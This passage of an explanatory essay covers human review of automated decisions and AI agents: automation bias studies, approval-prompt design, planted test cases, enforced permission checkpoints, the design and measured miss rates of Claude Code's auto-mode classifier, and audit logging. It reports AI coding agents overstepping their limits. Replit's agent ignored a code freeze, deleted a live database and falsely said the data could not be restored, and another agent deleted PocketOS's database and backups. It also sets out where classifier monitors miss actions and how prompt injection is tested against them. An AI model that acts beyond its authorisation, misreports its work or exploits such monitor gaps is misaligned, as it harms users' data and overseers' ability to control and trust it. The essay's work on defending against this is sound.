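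The second objection is that a government agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, even if that official rarely notices the flaws. Oversight then gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and software vendors avoid accountability for the harm the algorithm causes. Green therefore proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

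Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues reply in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated systems' errors in some studies. They argue that oversight reduces risk when the person has enough power over the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to act on it, and the right intentions. Self-control includes the ability to pay attention, which a person watching a fleet of self-driving cars may lose through boredom. Anthropic's testers had the power to refuse but probably lacked attention and a reason to care, and a better review process might supply both.

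Some evidence also suggests that artificial experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without it. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. Studies in which experts did tasks similar to their usual work found weak automation bias or none. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI system cut the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. However, each figure is based on only 30 readings, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment did much worse.

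These replies weaken Green's first objection, since some people in some settings do catch errors, but the demand for evidence still holds. An insurer that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch has no grounds for offering them as a safeguard, however experienced they are.

### Changing what reviewers do

#### Fewer and larger decisions

The difference between plans and permission prompts in Claude Code suggests asking people to review whole plans instead of single steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some agents already do this, but that most approval prompts in commercial products still show one raw command on a single line. Reviewing a plan lets people judge the purpose of an action as well as the action itself, and it interrupts them less often.

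Reducing interruptions is not enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and a second relied on a model to review them. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

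The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the results imply that this group's system blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, against about 60% for people who decided everything one at a time. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the system still asked them about most actions. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Yan compared complete designs, so the experiment can't establish why approval was so common. But the remaining prompts still concerned single actions, and people in this group approved a larger share of the seven unrequested actions than people in either other group. The rules also didn't reliably reduce the total time people spent, including setup.

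A tool that learns from past approvals could make matters worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that a repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference. If the tool treats it as a preference, it can permanently allow something a person approved only because they were tired.

Designers also have to decide when to ask a person about a large decision. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points instead of only at the end. This preference doesn't show that people catch more errors that way, but an earlier check gives them a chance to catch a mistake before later steps build on it.

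#### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who has already decided to refuse a claim will find it harder to approve a proposal to pay it without checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. The claims office could hide the software's proposal until the reviewer has read the file and entered a decision. If the decision and the proposal differed, the reviewer would have to look again.

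Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the software's suggestion may become too attached to their first answer. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their initial assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. Judging first may therefore suit cases where reviewers are good and the software's errors are hard to spot once someone has read its reasoning. It suits routine cases less well because every case needs a full review. It is also hard to apply to an agent's commands, because the user hasn't worked out what the next command should be.

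#### Showing effects instead of commands

Approving a routine-looking prompt to run "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and people's files, gives this example. Uninformative approval prompts were a factor in 31 of the reports. In 80 reports, some of them among those 31, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

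Sometimes a reviewer can't catch an error even with a full description of the next action. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, and the reviewer can see the problem only if they know where the report's contents came from.

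Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used this example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* to design a prompt that shows the combined effect of the agent's steps next to the user's original restriction. They compared four kinds of prompt in a study of 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmful and six harmless requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
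|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it by effect probably made decisions faster, but it is uncertain whether this helped people catch harmful requests. The adjusted estimate was an improvement of 7.9 percentage points, with a range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on several linked steps, neither of the two prompts with the most information did better than the other. The accuracy of an effect statement also depends on the software that produces it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor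 detected 89.2% of violations, and a reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, a far higher share than anyone would meet in normal use. If only 10 requests in 1,000 were harmful and people refused at the same rates, replacing the short description with the effect prompt would stop about 3 more harmful requests and about 58 more harmless ones per 1,000. Each decision would also take about twice as long. The effect prompt is therefore worth using for bank transfers but not for opening files.

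According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For the claims office, links to the policy clause and the weather record would be more useful than a fluent paragraph explaining why the claim is valid.

Warning reviewers about a particular case can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which were deliberately wrong. Some of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The trial didn't test the accuracy figure and the ratings separately, and the ratings would mislead reviewers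 wherever the three models shared a mistake.

#### Time and the authority to refuse

Reviewers need enough time to open the evidence, and the office can calculate how much it gives them. Reviewing 2,000 claims a month at ten minutes each takes about 333 hours. If the reviewers have only 200 hours, the average review lasts six minutes, whatever the manual specifies. Extra time doesn't replace useful information, though. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took longer with the chronological log than with the effect prompt and caught no more. Changes in review time over a shift are also worth tracking. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) notes that the radiologists in the mammogram experiment read faster as it went on, which could reflect either practice or less careful reading.

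A reviewer with time and evidence may still approve a doubtful claim if refusing it causes trouble. The UK regulator's draft guidance expects reviewers to have the authority to change a decision, but that authority does little if a supervisor questions every refusal but no approvals, or if bonuses depend on the number of claims closed. Sterz and colleagues' conditions explain why, since a person under such pressure may have the power to stop a mistake without being free to use it. There is less evidence on these pressures than on prompt design, but the experiment with 2,784 people supports making refusal take no more effort than approval.

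Reviewers should also have some responsibility for what they approve. Dratsch suggested in the RSNA release that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. An office that punished only wrong approvals would encourage its staff to refuse everything, so it also needs to follow up wrong refusals.

### What a low override rate can mean

Managers often judge a review process by its override rate, the share of the software's proposals that reviewers change. If reviewers never change a correct proposal, the override rate is the share of proposals that are wrong, *e*, multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate, *k*. Very different processes can therefore have the same override rate.

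| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that are wrong | 1% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 9% |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Errors that take effect per 1,000 reviewed claims | 1 | 91 |
| Planted errors caught out of 100 (expected) | 90 | 9 |

An office with good software and attentive reviewers can have the same override rate as one with poor software and reviewers who barely pay attention, so a manager can't tell them apart from that rate alone. Setting a target for overrides wouldn't help, because the attentive reviewers could raise their rate only by changing correct decisions.

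The last row shows how to separate the two cases. If an office secretly adds claims with known errors to the queue, the share that reviewers stop estimates *k*. Dividing the override rate by *k* estimates *e*. In Office B, 0.9% divided by 0.09 is 10%, so the test reveals a problem with the software as well as with the reviewers. The calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, and if the office first removes overrides that were themselves mistakes.

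### Planting test cases

The swapped command in Anthropic's study was a planted test case. The office could make one for claims by taking a claim that experienced staff have already verified and altering the evidence, for instance by changing the network company's record of Laura's power cut from 20 hours to two. The software's summary would still give 20 hours and recommend payment. The altered claim has to look like any other in the queue, and approving it must not trigger a real payment. Afterwards, the office should show the reviewer the error.

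If the office planted 20 claims a month among the 2,000 real ones, it would have 100 results after five months. If the reviewers caught 60 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between about 50% and 69%. At the office's prices, reviewing the middle band pays for itself at any catch rate above about 28%, so even this small test would be enough to show that the review is worth its cost, though it would not reliably detect a drop from 60% to 55%.

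Planting too many errors would distort the measurement. Twenty extra errors hardly change a queue that already contains 355, but if only one agent command in 10,000 is dangerous, planting one in every hundred would make dangerous commands a hundred times as common. Users would soon expect them and look more carefully than they normally do. For rare dangers, the office needs to spread a few planted cases over many reviewers and a long period.

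Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend scoring false alarms as well as misses, since someone who rejects everything would otherwise look like a perfect reviewer. They use a standard measure of how well a person separates bad cases from good ones,

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d′* of zero means that the person refuses good and bad cases equally often. Suppose one claims reviewer catches 60% of planted errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct proposals, while another catches 80% but wrongly changes 40%. Their scores are about 2.3 and 1.1. The second reviewer stops more errors mainly by objecting to more of everything.

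Estimating such scores reliably takes a fair number of cases. In Gan and Gan's example, 100 cases with errors and 100 without give a standard error of about 0.25, which is enough to distinguish these two reviewers but not two whose scores differ by 0.2. The office will usually learn more by pooling results across its staff than by ranking individuals.

The office can also give similar planted cases to reviewers with and without the software's proposal. If they catch 85% without it and 60% with it, the proposal is probably leading them to overlook errors they could find, and it's worth trying having them judge each case before seeing the proposal. If they catch 60% either way, hiding the proposal won't help, and they may need better evidence or more training. Comparing results from the start and end of a shift would test for fatigue. The office should repeat these tests periodically, partly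 because reviewers may lose skill after months of relying on software.

Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted cases, but not which ones. If the office used planted cases mainly to punish people, reviewers would have a reason to refuse anything unusual or to warn each other about suspected tests. A missed case is often as informative about the screen, the workload or the instructions as about the reviewer.

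Planted cases test reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. An office that uses altered power-cut records and forged invoices won't learn whether its reviewers would notice the software misreading a new policy clause. To find errors that nobody anticipated, the office has to examine real claims and work out the right answers from scratch.

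## Enforcing decisions in software

When a reviewer at the claims office refuses a payment, the refusal matters only if the payment software can't send the money anyway. There are some well-documented failures of this kind with coding agents, because people often tell an agent not to do something but leave it able to do it.

### A code freeze in words only

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software on request. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* quotes one of his directives: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code anyway, and it also deleted the production database,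 which held the app's live data: 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies.

The agent had direct access to that database throughout. At the time, Replit used a single database for previews, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* also reported. SaaStr had not realised this. Lemkin's instructions covered the code and the data, but the permissions did not protect either of them.

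The agent later said it deleted the data because it panicked at empty search results. Its explanations deserve little weight, since it also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the restore worked.

Replit soon gave each app separate development and live databases. The agent now works on the development database and cannot modify the live one, although for most apps it can view a read-only copy of the live data. When the user publishes a new version, Replit flags any database changes that could remove data and applies the changes to the live database only after the user approves them. The agent therefore cannot delete live records by itself, even if it ignores every instruction.

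The freeze was harder to enforce. On 20 July Lemkin complained in a post that apps like Replit offered no way to enforce one. Seconds later, he said, the agent broke his latest freeze. Replit added a planning mode, in which people can discuss the app with the agent without risking changes, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. The agent can do its job without access to live data, but it needs permission to edit code for most of what people ask it to do. A real freeze would have to temporarily remove that permission.

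### An approval checkpoint, step by step

Suppose an agent at the claims office proposes to pay 12,000 dollars to a family whose pipes have burst. A checkpoint that sends the proposal to a person for review has several steps, and a fault at any of them can make the reviewer's decision irrelevant.

#### The proposal

The checkpoint needs the exact action the software will carry out, including the account, amount and claim number, because the agent's own summary might get one of these wrong. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, places the checkpoint at the gateway between the agent and the systems it uses, so that the check comes before the agent can act.

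A common fault is to protect only one of the routes to an action. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Railway, which hosted the database, delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers requested them on its website, but carried out requests from programs immediately. Railway has since recovered the data and applied the delay to both routes, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

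#### Allow, deny or ask

A rule then allows an action, denies it, or refers it to a person. The office might allow payments up to 1,000 dollars, deny any above the policy limit, and refer the rest. AWS instead suggests letting medium-risk actions go ahead and notifying an operator. This suits actions the office can easily undo, because nobody has to respond before they happen.

The office also has to choose what happens when no rule matches. Asking a person or denying the action is safer than allowing it, since nobody can list every possible action in advance.

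Over time, people tend to widen the rules for convenience. A reviewer tired of approving one plumber's invoices might add a rule that allows payments to every known supplier. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Permissions can also be too broad from the start. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used an access token, a digital key that identifies a program to a service. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete stored data. The written rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but did not mention databases. Railway offered more limited tokens,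 but Abdelwahab accepts that it wasn't obvious which kind to choose.

#### The pause

If the answer is "ask", the software has to hold the payment and save the proposed action, what the agent has done so far and what comes next. Otherwise, a restart during the wait could make the agent repeat earlier steps, such as sending the family a first instalment. AWS recommends giving the reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the steps so far.

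The reviewer may be away, so the office has to set a timeout and decide what happens when it expires. Otherwise the agent could wait indefinitely. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. The worst choice is to count silence as approval, which turns what Baum and Laux call a gate into a switch. Claude Code has a mode for unattended scripts that avoids this by denying every action that would otherwise need a prompt. Denial is a sensible default for deleting a database. A second reviewer would be better for the family with burst pipes, who shouldn't lose a payment because the first reviewer was ill.

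#### The answer

The reviewer's approval should cover one payment of 12,000 dollars to one account, and it should expire. Software can enforce this with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the details of the action. If the amount or the account changes, the code changes too. The payment system releases a payment only if its fingerprint matches that of the payment the reviewer saw, and only once.

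The most common mistake in enforcing approvals is to treat approval of one action as approval of a whole category. This does little harm when the category is narrow, such as running one fixed set of software tests. But if approving a plumber's invoice also approved all of that plumber's later invoices, the reviewer would have agreed to amounts that were not yet known.

#### Execution and logging

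After a reviewer approves a claim, a colleague may pay it or the insurer may change the rules before the software makes the payment. The software should therefore check the action again just before carrying it out. Claude Code does something similar with network access. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it reuses permission to contact a particular address only until new content enters the conversation, and discards all such permissions if the user changes the rules.

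Another approach is to run the action provisionally and then decide whether to keep the result. In the test system described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), the software rolls back a blocked command and gives the agent the reason. This works for changes to files, but software can't roll back a payment that has reached someone else's bank.

A check is worth little if the agent can edit it, so Claude Code doesn't automatically approve changes to its own settings files, except in the mode that skips permission prompts. It also ignores any auto mode rules stored in a project's own folder, because a project downloaded from a stranger could otherwise come with its own permissions. However, when Claude Code asks the user about a change to its settings, one of the possible answers approves all settings edits for the rest of the session, and settings are where such broad approval could do the most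 damage.

The checkpoint should keep its own log of the result instead of relying on the agent's report, and the agent should not be able to change that log. For example, Claude Code's auto mode blocks the agent from writing to its own session transcripts by default.

### Fixed rules and classifiers

Either a fixed rule or a classifier can decide whether to allow an action, deny it or ask a person. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same action every time, so the office can test it in advance to predict what it will do. Its answer doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent is. But it can use only the facts its author wrote into it, such as the name of a command or the size of a payment.

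Many of the restrictions people care about don't fit that form. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, looked for security rules in 481 public instruction files that developers had written for Claude Code. A language model identified 870 rules, and two security practitioners checked a sample to see which ones the product's built-in controls could enforce. By the strictest standard, only 4.4% had a matching control. Looser standards, which also counted controls that covered part of a rule, gave 14% to 17%.

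| Written rule | Can a built-in control enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Never publish this software package | Yes, by denying the publishing command |
| Commit and push code only when asked | Yes, by asking the user each time |
| Publish the package only when making a release | No, because the control can't tell whether this is a release |
| Never commit secrets | No, because the control doesn't read the content |
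| Delete the team only after all its members have shut down | No, because the control can't see whether they have |

A team may enforce the other rules with its own code or other tools, so the study doesn't show that they were unprotected. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in a set of files that one practitioner read in full. Still, the developers wrote all of these rules as ordinary sentences in the same file and received no indication of which ones Claude Code could enforce.

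A classifier based on a language model can apply rules like these because it reads the context. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A fixed rule could ban all deletions or allow them all. A classifier can take into account that the user never named this job and that it might belong to somebody else. But it can also misjudge what the user meant, and its designers can't list in advance the cases it will get wrong.

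The two approaches work best together, with fixed rules for actions that should never happen and a classifier for those that are acceptable only in some circumstances. The claims office could use a fixed rule to stop any payment above the policy limit, but it would need a classifier or a person to tell whether a mother's letter really agrees to a payment into her son's account.

### How auto mode decides

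Claude Code's auto mode combines the two. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its three-tier design as of March 2026.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | The action runs |
| 2 | Creating and editing files inside the project folder | The action runs |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and files elsewhere | The classifier decides |

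In the first tier, auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run any code. Otherwise, rules that people had widened for convenience would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. The user's deny rules and rules that require a prompt still apply. The second tier relies on version control, which lets a developer review and reverse the agent's edits.

#### What the classifier sees

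In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and the actions the agent had taken or proposed, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions, such as the text of a web page.

Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved, for example by claiming the user had already agreed. It removed the results because they may contain prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in a file or web page to hijack the agent. If a hidden instruction led the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier would still detect that the user had never asked for the passwords to be sent, even without access to the instruction. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

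Under this design, if the agent proposes to delete a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search or made it up. But Anthropic found that adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overstepping, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read. When it saw only the agent's actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

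#### Two stages

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model then reasons step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

The second stage checks only the actions that the first stage flags, so it can release a flagged action but can't stop one that the first stage allowed. It therefore reduces false stops but increases misses, and Anthropic measured both effects.

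| March 2026 results | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions stopped (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overstepping actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of every 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would stop 850, and both stages together would stop 40. If the agent also attempted ten overstepping actions in that time, the first stage alone would miss about 0.7 of them on average, and both stages together would miss about 1.7. Adding the second stage therefore avoids 810 false stops but lets through one more overstepping action on average. That trade is worthwhile if the action deletes a scratch file, but not if it deletes a company's customer records. A false stop is a fairly minor problem here, because the agent receives a refusal and usually finds another way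 to do the task.

The 17% figure represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overstepping that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. When one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, for example, the classifier took this as consent to a force push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The claims office faces the same question of consent with the storm payment to the son.

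Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement over running with no checks, but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action. Few people may review that carefully, given that Anthropic's paid testers later caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did.

#### Hard denials and the return to a person

Users can override some of the classifier's rules by asking for a specific action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. By August 2026 Anthropic had also added a category of hard denials, for actions the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. By default the category covers sending code or secrets to outside destinations. Users who want to do this have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

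Consent cannot override a hard denial, but a model still has to recognise that an action falls into the denied category. Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode therefore recommends that organisations use a fixed deny rule, which applies before the classifier sees the action, for anything that must never happen. Anthropic gives similar advice about limits that users state in conversation. The classifier will enforce an instruction such as "don't push", but it rereads the conversation each time and can lose the instruction when compaction shortens the transcript. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was lost in the same way.

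If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. An allowed action resets the consecutive count but not the session total. When the user approves an action, auto mode resumes.

At a false stop rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach 20 blocks. With the first stage alone, it would take about 235, and the user would soon be interrupted frequently again. False stops often have a common cause. If they were independent, three in a row would almost never happen. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about which of the user's systems are trusted. They can also mean that an agent keeps working towards something the user wouldn't want. In either case, the user can supply the missing information.

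In March, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. By September, the agent carried on with its other work, though the blocked action still didn't run. This wastes less work, but it also gives an agent that keeps trying to overstep more attempts. If the classifier fails to produce a verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

### Harder tests and later changes

Error rates measured on ordinary work don't carry over to ambiguous tasks. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April with 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the permitted scope or the level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

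Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 actions fell in the second tier, edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the 160 actions it did review, it still missed 70.3% of the overstepping ones and stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be difficult, so their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The figures fit Anthropic's diagnosis that the classifier has most trouble deciding what the user has agreed to. They also show that a company whose staff tend to give vague instructions can't rely on a published error rate.

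Anthropic has since changed the classifier, which now also reads the project's instruction file and runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier also takes into account whether code is going to a public or private destination, since a command that is routine for a private destination can leak code if the destination is public.

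Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested some of these changes by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those that the old version missed, but it also missed about 2% of those that the old version caught. So the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks that Apollo had shown Anthropic. Apollo's attacks were more malicious than the overstepping in the March test, so the 7% can't be compared with the 17%.

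Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The test reveals little about how much auto mode helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without such checks. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automated review in general. In Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with an automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

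Auto mode now makes the decision for many more people. It has been the default for most subscribers since August. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while scripted runs still started in manual mode. Gusto, a payroll software company, found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block. The classifier therefore intervenes regularly in real work, but this figure doesn't measure how often it is right.

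### Binding decisions that are wrong

A working checkpoint guarantees that somebody or something made the required decision before the action took place, but not that the decision was a good one. If Replit warns a user that an update will delete a column of customer addresses, and the user approves it without reading the warning, the software will still delete the addresses. At the claims office, a checkpoint will enforce a refusal whether or not it was made carefully.

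Software also enforces a badly written rule in every case. Suppose the office blocks all payments to foreign bank accounts to prevent fraud. A clerk told only to be wary of such accounts might still pay a claimant who had moved abroad, but the checkpoint will block every such payment until somebody changes the rule. The people affected therefore need a way to reach someone who can change it.

An enforced delay can limit the damage from a bad decision when the action is hard to reverse. Railway's customers now have 48 hours to cancel a deletion, including one they approved themselves. The claims office could hold large payments for a day after approval to give itself time to notice mistakes, but the family with burst pipes would then wait another day for their money.

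## Keeping records and auditing the cases no person saw

If the claims office refuses a payment in March, the claimant may ask why in November. By then the office may have updated the model and changed the threshold, and the reviewer may have left. Whether anybody can answer depends on what the software recorded at the time.

### What a decision record holds

These hypothetical records cover one claim that went to a reviewer and one that the software settled alone.

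| Part of the record | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Claim form, four photographs, policy, weather record | Claim form, policy, power company's record |
| Versions | Model 3.2, payment rules of 1 June | Model 3.2, payment rules of 1 June |
| Proposal and score | Pay 1,400 dollars, 0.91 | Pay 250 dollars, 0.98 |
| Threshold in force | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Route and reason | Reviewer, because the score was too low | Automatic, because the score was high enough and no other rule required a person |
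| What the reviewer saw | Summary and photographs, but not the weather record | No reviewer |
| Time spent | 6 minutes 40 seconds | None |
| Reviewer's answer and reason | Refuse, because the damage looks older than the storm | None |
| What was executed | Refusal letter sent, no payment | 250 dollars paid, bank confirmed |

The office should save the input as it stood when the software made its proposal. Otherwise, anyone who reopens the file will also see documents that arrived later, and won't know whether the software misread the evidence or never had it. The office should also save the threshold that applied at the time. If a manager lowered it to 0.90 for one busy week after a storm, an automatic payment on a score of 0.93 followed the rule that week but would have broken it in any other.

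*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, also records the authority of any person who approves a decision and any changes that person made. If the claimant in case A appeals, it will matter that the reviewer had the power to refuse and never opened the weather record.

Agents need longer records because they take many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log each use of a tool and its result, along with the agent's reasoning and the plans it rejected. The reasoning is worth keeping but isn't reliable evidence of what happened. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that nobody could restore his database.

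An ordinary log of approvals and refusals leaves out most of this. *Brain API* (2026) describes software that ranks the ways of serving an agent's request and picks the best one that policy allows. The researchers could answer all six of their audit questions from the software's full decision record, but only two from a conventional checker's log. They chose the questions themselves, so that score proves little. They also recomputed 10 decisions from the record alone and got the same answer each time. The claims office could run the same test on some old claims by checking that the saved scores, thresholds and rules lead to the recorded routes.

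### An entry for every route

When a reviewer decides a claim, the approval screen can record the decision. The software settles another 8,000 claims each month without a reviewer, and the office has no record of why they skipped review unless the routing rule logs the reason. AWS advises companies to log every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time. An office that logged only those decisions would have 2,000 entries a month and nothing on the other claims.

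*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a design that sorts an agent's actions into three tiers: those that need no approval, those that need an analyst's countersignature, and those that need a named person's explicit approval. The software logs the tier of every action and the reason for choosing it, even when no person will see the action.

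These entries also make an audit possible, since the office can't draw a random sample of automatic decisions without a complete list of them. When an auditor finds a mistake, the office can use the entries to find others like it. For example, if one version of the model misread a hail clause, the office can pull up every hail claim that version settled.

### Missing entries in a genuine log

Suppose the office tells its regulator that a person reviews every claim scoring below 0.95. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a statement like this until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The office could instead state that, for every claim paid or refused in March, a reviewer made a decision before the outcome if the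 score was below 0.95.

The claims software's own log can't prove even this narrower statement. Suppose a person reviewed every low-scoring claim in March except one, which the software paid without making an entry. The log would be the same if that claim had never existed, so an auditor who has only the log can't tell whether a person reviewed every low-scoring claim. Zhao uses this argument to prove that digital signatures don't solve the problem. A hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, doesn't solve it either. Both help to show that nobody has altered the entries, but neither reveals an event that the software never logged. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain on an agent program's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program exposed all 28.

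The office therefore needs a second record that the claims software doesn't write. It can compare the log with the bank's list of payments to find any payment with no matching entry. An unlogged refusal wouldn't appear on the bank's list because no money moves, so the office should also compare the log with an independent list of the claims it received.

A statement about every claim, such as "every claim was paid with the required approval", is easier to disprove than to prove. One payment with no approval in the log is enough to disprove it, provided the log is complete. If part of the log is missing, the reviewer may have approved the payment, so the auditor should report that the question can't be settled and name the missing record.

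### What reviews and appeals leave out

Complete records show what happened to each claim, but not whether the decision was right. Reviewers can find errors in the claims they receive, but unless someone checks the rest, the office can't tell the 80 errors above the threshold from the 7,920 correct decisions there.

Appeals reveal some of these errors, but not a representative sample. Suppose 50 of the 80 are overpayments and 30 are wrongful refusals. If a third of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and nobody reports an overpayment, the office learns of 10 errors, all wrongful refusals. If developers corrected the software using only those cases, it would pay more readily, and the unreported overpayments would probably increase.

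### The random audit

Suppose the office audits a random 300 of the month's 8,000 automatic decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The office can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 80 errors a month.

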